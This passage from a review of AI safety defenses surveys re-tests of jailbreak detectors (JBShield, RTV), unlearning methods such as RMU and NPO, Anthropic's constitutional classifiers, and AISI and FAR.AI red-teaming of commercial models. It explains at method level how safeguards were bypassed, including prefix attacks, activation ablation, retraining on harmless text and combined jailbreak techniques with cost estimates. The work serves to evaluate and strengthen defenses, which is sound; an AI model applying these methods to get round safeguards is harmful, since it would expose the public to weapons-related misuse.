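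*Revisiting JBShield* reports the last result as 53.4%, which is 47 divided by 88. Measured over all 100 requests, the success rate is 47%, which is just below the threshold for counting a defense as broken and no better than the second attack's rate. Recalibrating the detector with 40 examples of each kind instead of 30 made the detector easier to beat, with 59 successes in 100 requests.

These figures cover the detector alone. Against the full defense, which also adjusts the model's internal states, the attack succeeded on 27 of the 100 requests, or 35 after the recalibration. JBShield as published is therefore more fairly described as weakened than as broken, even though the re-test's subtitle uses the word "breaking". The evidence comes from one model, and a longer search might have raised the success rate above half.

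The attacker in the re-test had full access to the model and the defense. Zhang and colleagues had assumed similar access in their own adaptive tests, so the re-test stayed within their threat model. It is unclear why they found 0%. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, they didn't describe the goal of their adaptive attack in detail, and no code for it was publicly available.

The same paper proposes a successor, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how strongly a prompt activates the model's refusal signal at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then compares these numbers with the usual patterns for harmless and harmful prompts, and flags any prompt that fits neither. RTV caught all 164 prompts designed to beat JBShield when the false-alarm rate was set at 5%, and 133 of them when it was set at 1%.

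An attack adapted to RTV succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps. But each search stopped after 600 steps and the average one used 515, so many attempts reached the limit. The attack also tried only to make prompts look harmless, although RTV lets through prompts that look like plain harmful requests too, on the assumption that the model will refuse them. RTV did worse than JBShield on some older attacks, catching 58% of PAIR prompts to JBShield's 77%.

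RTV's inventors ran all of these tests themselves, as JBShield's inventors had, so RTV still counts as untested.

Zhang and colleagues released JBShield's code, but only organizations that run their own models can use it, because the method reads and changes a model's internal states. As with Meta SecAlign, others could have used the defense, but the code's release is not evidence that they did.

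### What the intervals measure

| Defense | Published | First damaging re-test | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | June 2024 | July 2024 | 1 month | Broken |
| JBShield | February 2025 | May 2026 | 15 months | Weakened |
| Meta SecAlign | July 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months | Broken |

JBShield lasted the longest of the three, but it isn't necessarily the strongest. The time from publication to failure includes the time before anyone seriously tries to break a defense, so one that nobody attacks can look secure for years. Attackers broke Circuit Breakers quickly, partly because its inventors made it easy to test. If auditors judged defenses by survival time alone, they would reward researchers whose defenses received little attention.

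The time from publication to failure also depends on which attackers are considered. Circuit Breakers lasted one month against an attacker who could change the model's embeddings. The human study a month later is more relevant to a company offering a chatbot, although it went beyond the single-turn attacks covered by the defense's claim.

### AI agents as re-testers

If much of the delay comes from a shortage of people willing to test defenses, AI agents could shorten it. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether agents can test defenses for image classifiers. An agent receives a defense's paper and code, and has to produce altered images that the classifier gets wrong.

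The March 2025 version of the benchmark contains 51 defense implementations from real research projects and 24 from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyze. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on the real defenses broke 21% of them and 54% of the course versions.

The course versions implement real published defenses, so the gap probably has a lot to do with the code, because research code is often badly documented and inconsistent. Giving an agent a paper describing a successful attack on the defense didn't help much, which suggests that the agents struggled to carry out an attack even when they knew the idea. Carlini and colleagues caution that a success on the benchmark doesn't prove that the original defense is broken, because some implementations are simplified or poorly tuned.

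These figures are old by AI standards, and current agents are much better at working with unfamiliar code. *Claudini* (2026) reports that automated research has already discovered better algorithms for attacking language models.

The three histories don't yet show that breaks are coming faster. The quickest break came in 2024, when two researchers made a few changes to an existing attack. Agents may matter more for defenses that no person has tested, if the code still runs. But an agent's failure to break a defense may not mean the defense works, since an automated attack failed against Circuit Breakers three months after Schwinn and Geisler had broken it.

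## Re-tests of unlearning methods

Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from a model, whereas most of the defenses described so far are meant to stop the model from using it. If the knowledge is gone, no jailbreak can extract it, and a company could publish the model's weights without worrying that somebody would undo its safety training.

The surest way to make a model forget something is to retrain it from scratch without the unwanted material. This is far too expensive to repeat for every book, person or dangerous topic, so unlearning methods are designed to get nearly the same result from a short round of extra training.

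### Removing knowledge or hiding it

A model that has lost a fact can give the same answers as one that hides it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference with an example. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it had dated from 1949, and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact, nothing in the final weights should depend on which year was right. In symbols,

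I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained model's weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require removing knowledge from a model, since knowledge nobody can reach does no harm. But testers can't try every way of reaching it, so they easily overestimate how well it is hidden.

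In a survey also titled *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or only suppress it. They suggest that a legal demand to delete someone's data may require removal, while suppression may be enough to block harmful answers. But several methods meant to remove knowledge turned out to hide it.

### How the main methods work

Language models learn by adjusting their weights to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse with the material to be forgotten. On its own it can quickly ruin the rest of the model, so researchers usually add a term that preserves other abilities. Training then reduces

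loss = log p(text to forget) − λ × log p(text to keep)

where p is the probability the model gives to a text and λ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping.

The first term can fall without limit, so training may go on damaging the model long after it has stopped producing the text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces that term with

(2/β) × log( 1 + (p / p₀)^β )

where p₀ is the probability the original model gave to the text and β is a constant. This expression levels off once p is far below p₀, which makes a collapse less likely.

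Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal states, much as Circuit Breakers does. It reduces

loss = ‖h(text to forget) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(text to keep) − h₀(text to keep)‖²

where h is the internal state at a chosen layer, h₀ is the same state in the original model, u is a random direction, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes the state toward noise when the model reads about a hazardous topic. The second keeps the state as it was for everything else. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression and the other two methods as attempts at removal.

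### Early claims about Harry Potter and hazardous knowledge

In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a Llama 2 model. They estimated what the model would have written if it had not been trained on the books, then trained it on those estimates. They reported in *Who's Harry Potter?* that about an hour of training on one GPU effectively erased the model's ability to recall the books, with little effect on standard benchmark scores.

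Lynch and colleagues ran several tests on this method in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). According to Deeb and Roger, Lynch and colleagues recovered information in several ways, including by changing the format of the questions. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adds that Lynch and colleagues could extract the knowledge from the unlearned model's internal states about as well as from the original model's.

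A team led by Nathaniel Li released the WMDP benchmark in 2024. It tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25%. The team also introduced an unlearning method called RMU, which lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

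RMU's developers claimed protection only against attackers without access to the weights. They reported that RMU also withstood some attacks that use the weights, including GCG, but that further training easily disabled it.

### Retraining on harmless or partial material

Retraining an unlearned model on hazardous text may simply teach it the subject again. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore used text that didn't contain the answers. They made models unlearn WMDP's hazardous material, then trained them on general background from public articles, such as an explanation of the types of flu virus. A language model graded the answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after the harmless training.

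Part of that rise may have little to do with hazardous knowledge. A score of 1 is the lowest possible, and in the example Hu and colleagues print, the unlearned model had stopped writing proper sentences. Answers were graded on how relevant and useful they looked, without being checked against the correct answers, so retraining could raise the score just by making the model coherent again.

Another of their tests is harder to explain this way. They trained a Llama 2 model on Harry Potter material, applied unlearning to remove it, and retrained the model on excerpts that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". The model produced her name again, with a success rate above 70% after light unlearning. Heavier unlearning made the name harder to recover.

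Hu and colleagues used a simpler experiment to test how a missing name could return. They taught a model lists of first names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", made it forget the lists, and retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" came back in every test when the original lists had repeated the pair seven times, in 97% of tests with five repetitions, in 23% with three, and in none with one. Unlearning had made both names less probable but had left the link between them, so retraining on "Anthony" also brought back "Mark".

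### Recovering facts the attacker never saw

If recovery always depended on such links, isolated facts would be fairly safe. Deeb and Roger tested this with facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. They divided each set of 785 facts into five equal parts and made the model forget all of them. They then retrained it on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They measured

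recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth part ÷ accuracy of the original model on the fifth part

with both models retrained in the same way. For facts learned during the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods they tried, which were gradient ascent with a term to preserve other abilities, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The attacker never supplied the facts in the fifth part, so the model must still have held them. Retraining on the other four parts had probably weakened a general tendency to hide the whole set.

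The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% means the retrained model scores 52.8%. Guessing alone gives 25%, so the retrained model has recovered 27.8 of the 35 points the original scored above chance, or about 79%.

Retraining a model is a much stronger test of unlearning when the retraining data leaves out the facts being tested. If the data includes them and the model relearns them quickly, nobody knows how quickly it would have learned them for the first time, and the retraining itself may have supplied the answers. Lynch and colleagues, for example, retrained their model on the first three Harry Potter books, and Hu and colleagues point out that those books directly answer some of the test questions.

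Deeb and Roger also ran a control with invented birthdays that a model had never seen. Training on four-fifths of them raised accuracy on the rest to at most 31.2%, so the procedure could teach the model very little about the birthdays left out. When they taught a model the birthdays and then made it forget them, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Benchmarks that use invented facts taught shortly before unlearning may therefore make a method look better than it would on knowledge from the original training.

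The test can still miss hidden knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create a difficult case by training a model to hide some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and their attack quickly restored it to 83%.

### When the attack supplies the answer

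Some researchers have extracted supposedly forgotten material with soft-token attacks, which add numbers directly to a model's input, like the embedding attack on Circuit Breakers. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an attacker who already knows the answer can adjust these numbers until the model prints it, even if the model never learned it. With ten or fewer soft tokens, the study made models print random strings of more than 400 characters, which came from the attack rather than the model's memory.

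The same objection applies more weakly to optimized prompts. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, searched for suffixes that would bring back knowledge about famous people when added to a question. The search favored suffixes that made the correct answers more probable, and in the version easiest for the attacker, it used the test questions themselves. A short suffix that has to work on many questions has little room to carry all the answers, but results on new questions are better evidence that the model still had the knowledge.

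The abstract reports that the attack recovered knowledge in 55.2% of the questions, and the introduction gives 54%, but these figures are probably the model's ROUGE-L recall score after the attack rather than a share of questions. ROUGE-L recall, which the chart behind these results plots, measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's reply. After NPO the model already scored about 40 without any attack, and the attack raised that score by at most 15.25 percentage points. NPO had probably left a good deal of the knowledge in place, and the attack recovered a modest amount more.

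### Recovering knowledge without retraining

Łucki and colleagues built each attack from little or no relevant information, so that the attacks would not supply the answers themselves. They compared RMU and NPO with ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

| Method | No attack | One optimized prefix for all questions | Training on ten harmless examples |
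|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 49.0% | 57.0% |

The prefix is text placed before a question. Łucki and colleagues optimized it on six questions and tested it on the whole set, so it is very unlikely to have contained the answers. When they tested it on a model unlearned with RMU, the prefix restored about 70% of the lost accuracy.

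RMU's developers had tested GCG, a similar attack, and found it ineffective. GCG normally adds text after a question, but by then the question's topic has already triggered RMU to fill the model's internal states with noise. The noise also spoils the gradient that guides the search. Łucki and colleagues put their text before the question and changed how they measured the search's progress. The original test had therefore failed to expose the weakness for much the same reason as the tests of image classifiers with obfuscated gradients.

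Another attack changed the model's internal states as it ran, without changing its weights. Łucki and colleagues calculated the average difference between the unlearned and original models' states at each layer, then removed the component in that direction from the unlearned model's states. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly more than the original. One average direction per layer can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so RMU had left nearly all of the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights.

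RMU was easier to reverse than refusal training in both attacks in the table. NPO was the hardest to reverse, but it also lowered the general-knowledge score more, from 58.1% to 52.1%. These results undermine the main reason for preferring unlearning to safety training, at least for the methods tested.

Multiple-choice scores may exaggerate what an attacker would gain, because the tester records the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model can't write a sensible answer. Some prefixes made the RMU model respond normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Hu and colleagues recovered multiple-choice answers from an RMU model but couldn't get it to complete sentences. The human jailbreak study, however, found that people could extract hazardous information from an RMU model by chatting with it.

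### A model that resisted every prompt

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026, first posted in 2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a model called Yi-6B forget 100 batches of scientific abstracts and computer code, one after another. Accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to zero. It stayed at or below 0.03% when they reworded the questions, added a jailbreak, showed the model five examples, or compressed the model by storing its weights less precisely. Retraining restored accuracy to 78.2%.

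The prompts had little chance of working, because unlearning had badly damaged the whole model. Even with a slightly gentler setting, accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep had fallen from 65.5% to 6.2%, and its score on school math problems had fallen from 39.6% to zero. The result still shows that a tester who tried only prompts and compression would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was permanently removed.

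The successful retraining is also ambiguous. Retraining on a tenth of the forgotten material restored accuracy to 67.3%, but that material could have retaught the model. Xu and colleagues also retrained on unrelated text, which couldn't have done this, and accuracy returned to 65.7% when they used as much of it as there was forgotten material. However, a model that regained its general ability to handle code and scientific prose would probably do fairly well on this measure even if it had lost the forgotten documents. Deeb and Roger's test, which uses isolated facts, doesn't have this problem.

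Xu and colleagues found one case that looked like lasting, targeted forgetting. A method called WAGLE, which changes only the most influential weights, lowered accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the material to be kept also fell substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is justified because they didn't retrain this model on any of the forgotten material.

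### Repairs and who has tested them

Yuan and colleagues proposed a repair modeled on adversarial training. At each step, the method searches for a change to the model's internal states that brings the knowledge back, then trains the model not to output that knowledge even with the change in place. Adding this method to NPO lowered the score on forgotten knowledge from 40.3 to 15.5, but it also lowered the score on related knowledge that the model should have kept, from 75.1 to 63.3. The abstract reports an improvement in forgetting of "over 53.5%", but the paper's results range from 9% to 61.5% depending on the method and model, and only three of twelve comparisons exceed 53.5%.

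Other defenses try to make a model hard to retrain. One of them, RepNoise, failed when Deeb and Roger re-tested it on a model its developers had supplied. After trying a wide range of training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they did by retraining the undefended original.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for these failures. A model's internal states vary a great deal in a few directions and only slightly in many others. Existing methods mostly change the few main directions, which many facts share, so retraining on almost any related material changes them back. Their simplified theory predicts that after T steps of retraining,

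share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is the amount of variation in a direction and c is a constant. A large σ² makes the reversal fast. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore ignores the main directions when it calculates the unlearning loss and concentrates the changes in the minor ones.

They tested MCU with Deeb and Roger's method on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%. CIR, in the table below, is another team's 2025 repair, which filters the main directions out of each training update. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that disrupts the parts of the network thought to store facts.

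| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The best combination ended at 31.6%, close to the 31.2% that Deeb and Roger's control reached on birthdays the model had never seen. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests retraining recovered little. Adding MCU to RMU alone made almost no difference, and most of the gain came from CIR.

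In an independent test by Xiao and colleagues, CIR did far better than plain RMU. But they used it as a baseline for their own method and had no reason to search for its particular weaknesses. They also tested SAM, a 2025 repair meant to find weights that small changes won't disturb, and its benefits were inconsistent. The evidence for MCU comes from its inventors, who left jailbreaks and compression for future work, so MCU counts as untested until someone else attacks it.

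Papers continue to report strong results for new methods. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports near-complete removal of the target knowledge, with a loss of 1.7% of general ability on WMDP and 3.1% on another benchmark. Given the history of RMU, such figures are weak evidence of removal unless the knowledge also remains absent after retraining.

### What an attacker needs

How much these failures matter depends on what attackers can do with the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model or change its internal states, and no one can recall the copies. The results of Deeb and Roger and of Łucki and colleagues mean that the older methods give such a model almost no protection against someone with modest skills.

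Hu and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. Harmless training material is especially hard to guard against in this case, because screening uploads for dangerous text would not flag an article about flu. The company can still filter customers' questions and the model's answers after fine-tuning.

The retraining results hardly matter if customers can only send prompts. The optimized prefix might still matter, because anyone can type it once someone has found it, but Łucki and colleagues needed the model's weights to find it. Yuan and colleagues got nearly the same results when they optimized their suffixes on the original model instead of the unlearned one. A company that has published the original model could therefore expose the unlearned version to this attack even if it keeps the new weights private.

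Whether a method counts as broken also depends on the threat model. Methods such as gradient ascent are meant to remove knowledge, so an attack breaks them if it brings most of that knowledge back by training the model on other facts. RMU's developers did not claim that it resists retraining, and had reported that weakness themselves. The prefix attack is a better reason to count RMU as broken, because the developers had reported resistance to the same kind of attack, although this verdict relies on using the share of lost accuracy recovered as the success rate.

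### Leaving the material out of training

A developer can avoid having to remove material from a model by never training the model on it. Deeb and Roger called filtering the training data and retraining from scratch impractical because the datasets are so large. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that filtering can be practical for a new model. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after automatically filtering out text related to biological threats, and the filtering took less than 1% of the total computing.

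The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what earlier defenses added after training could withstand. They showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. In the RMU model, training on just ten harmless examples had restored most of the hazardous knowledge. An attacker who retrains a filtered model has to teach it the subject, which takes relevant material and much more computation.

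These results come from the team that built the models. The models are also small, so it isn't clear how well filtering would work on a larger model that can infer missing facts from what it knows. Filtering also can't help with a model that has already been trained, or when someone asks after training for their data to be deleted. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example because a search tool had retrieved it.

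## Outside tests of safeguards on deployed models

The defenses covered so far are mostly single methods that other researchers attacked in a laboratory. A company that runs a model on its own servers can combine several methods. It can screen requests and answers, ban suspicious accounts, patch reported weaknesses, and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Testers of these combined defenses often measure the time or money needed to get past them, rather than the share of attacks that succeed.

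### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has described its safeguards in unusual detail. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They reasoned that an amateur would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to build such a weapon.

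Training the classifiers starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content in plain English. For example, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The team then translates and rephrases these and wraps them in known jailbreaks to get more variety. It also adds harmless conversations so that the classifiers don't learn to block too much. If a new danger appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new training data.

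One classifier reads the request, and another reads the answer while the model is still writing it. The second has to judge the whole answer from its beginning, because the user can already see the first words. Its training reduces

loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + sum over t of (error in predicting, from the first t tokens, whether the whole answer is harmful)

where λ is a constant. The system cuts the answer off as soon as the predicted chance of harm passes a threshold.

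### What the bounty showed

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A program compared each answer with a list of the details a full answer should contain.

No participant got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and none got more than six answered when Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as that model. One report appeared to be a complete success, but it relied on a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The error was outside the classifier, but a real attacker could still have exploited it.

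The paper's headline figure of more than 3,000 hours of attacks is the low end of an estimate from usage logs. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, or about 12 hours per person if all 405 people took part. Many short attempts may miss something that one expert would find in a few weeks of steady work.

The prototype also refused many harmless requests. For practical use, the team trained a different set of classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons. These raised the share of refused requests on Anthropic's Claude.ai service by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In an automated test, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. But the bounty participants spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not the later system with its modest increases in refusals and computation.

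In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public for about a week. Four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, and the company judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

### A second version

A year after the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described two weaknesses in the original design. An attacker could scatter a request through harmless text so that the first classifier missed it, or get the model to disguise its answer, which the second classifier couldn't identify as harmful without seeing the request.

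Attacks like these can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The large difference between the two attacks suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance less.

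The main repair was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. A two-stage version needs less compute because a small classifier checks all traffic and passes only about 10% of it to a larger one. Paid testers attacked all three designs with eight forbidden questions. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

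| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |

The exchange classifier appears about twice as strong as the original, but testers found only two vulnerabilities in it, so this estimate is uncertain. If both systems were equally weak, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be in the exchange classifier. The time testers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is stronger. Four techniques got all eight questions answered on the original design, after what testers reported as an average of 27 hours. Only one technique did so on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

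No bounty participant got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions fully. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a lot of effort, so it was weaker than the bounty results suggested.

This weakens the evidence for the final system, which rests on the same kind of test. In more than 1,700 hours, no tester found a technique that drew full answers to all eight questions. The final system adds a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the chance of harm from the main model's internal states:

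chance of harm = σ(w · ψ + b)

where ψ stands for the internal states, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1, as before. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has to calculate those states anyway.

In a trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests. It cost about 40 times less to run than the exchange classifier, and about 27 times less than the original design, because the exchange classifier was about 50% more expensive than the original. Sharma and colleagues had presented the original's costs as acceptable, but Cunningham and colleagues write that those costs limited its use.

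Safeguards can also place a heavy burden on one group of users even when the average burden is low. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company still blocks work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for research or an attack.

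Outsiders did much of the attacking in these studies, but Anthropic chose the questions, scored the answers and published the results. Only Anthropic could measure refusals and computing use on its own traffic. Confirming that the safeguards work requires testers who set their own standard of success.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards for several leading companies. Its staff pose as attackers and try to build universal jailbreaks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that they succeeded against every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so these jailbreaks didn't have the drawback that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

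The same report describes large improvements. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to bypass the first system's safeguards using a publicly known weakness. Bypassing the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new technique, about 40 times as much effort. AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's method of training models to reason about safety rules.

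Two systems are too few to establish a trend, especially since AISI chose them and doesn't name them. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. The time an expert needs to break a system depends on luck and on what the expert has learned from earlier systems. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI called the time to a successful attack "a pretty rough metric". AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

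A model can be well defended on one subject and poorly on another. Davies put the time needed to get past safeguards at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies often build extra monitors for only one subject. Requests that have few harmless uses may also be easier to block. Even within one subject, AISI found that models sometimes answered a harmful request without any jailbreak.

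Safeguards are weakest on models with public weights, which Davies described as about 15 times easier to break. Anyone who runs such a model can turn off its monitors.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on GPQA accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. AISI concludes that protection depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its safeguards.

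In February 2026 AISI researchers published an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against some of the strongest commercial safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers.

### Testing four companies with the same attacks

AISI's comparisons are anonymous, so customers can't use them to tell which product is better protected. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published named results in July 2026, when public comparisons between companies were rare. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, argues in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that people put enormous effort into measuring what models can do and almost none into measuring whether their safeguards hold, though AISI's work shows that this is an exaggeration.

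*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code collections and online forums. Twenty-three can be used on their own to make a harmful request. The rest strengthen an attack, for example by giving the model a role to play, putting the text into code, or adding a follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced attacker put together.

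The testers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subject areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests whose wording didn't reveal bad intent, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were plainly harmful.

Timm and colleagues tested the combinations in stages because running every combination on every request would have cost too much. A combination first had to succeed on four of eight requests in a subject area, and then on half of another 24. They ran those that passed both stages on all 72 requests. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one subject area.

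| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

The older models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Experience made a large difference against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% were, compared with 2%. Both sets of attacks worked best in roughly the same subject areas, so the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had also found.

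Newer models weren't always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The results apply to the versions tested. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, about two weeks after the withdrawn model returned with a new classifier (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards a few weeks later, so the July result for biology may no longer hold.

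### How FAR.AI calculated the prices

Each price in the table is the amount the team spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, that is roughly $3,700 divided by 63. This average is a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be slight variations on one idea.

Timm and colleagues therefore also modeled an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works reliably:

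cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

The attacker gives each combination a quick trial of eight attempts and runs the full test of 103 only on those that pass. With 103 attempts, the attacker can usually tell a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If s is the share that pass the quick trial, then

attempts per combination = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

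If one combination in ten passes, the average is 17.5 attempts instead of 103. In the model, the average also rises when the successful combinations closely resemble one another.

By this method, a universal jailbreak for one subject area costs $102–206 on Grok 4.5 and $307–581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. An attacker who skips the quick trial would pay about five to eleven times as much. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that both models broke for under $300. The simple averages are below that amount for both models, but the more careful estimate for Gemini is not.

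The choice of method can change which subject area looks weakest. The announcement prices a cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5 at $24, which makes cyber the model's cheapest area by the simple average. In the more careful estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four areas at $206. The announcement also describes a $58 attack that works in every subject area, but $58 is the average for jailbreaks that work in at least one area, and none of them was universal in biology.

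For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200 to find this way, if one exists. The estimate uses a standard statistical rule that if N random tries all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/N, which is 0.3% for 1,000 tries. An attacker would then expect to try hundreds of combinations.

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same $14,200 figure for biology. It reflects the size of the test more than the strength of either model, since a larger test with no successes would have given a higher figure. It applies only to someone who picks at random from FAR.AI's toolkit. An attacker with a better method could pay much less, and one without the toolkit might pay more.

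### What the leaderboard could have missed

Three automated checks determined whether each answer counted as a success. Timm and colleagues compared the results with human judgments of 600 answers. The checks wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes.

In biology, the checks missed a third of successes. If that rate applied to every attack, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The lack of biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore be partly due to the scoring. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the same checks found some on Grok 4.3.

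Scoring errors are less likely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. Human reviewers read 100 answers from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real jailbreaks after rechecking disputed cases. But both models predate the two at the top of the leaderboard.

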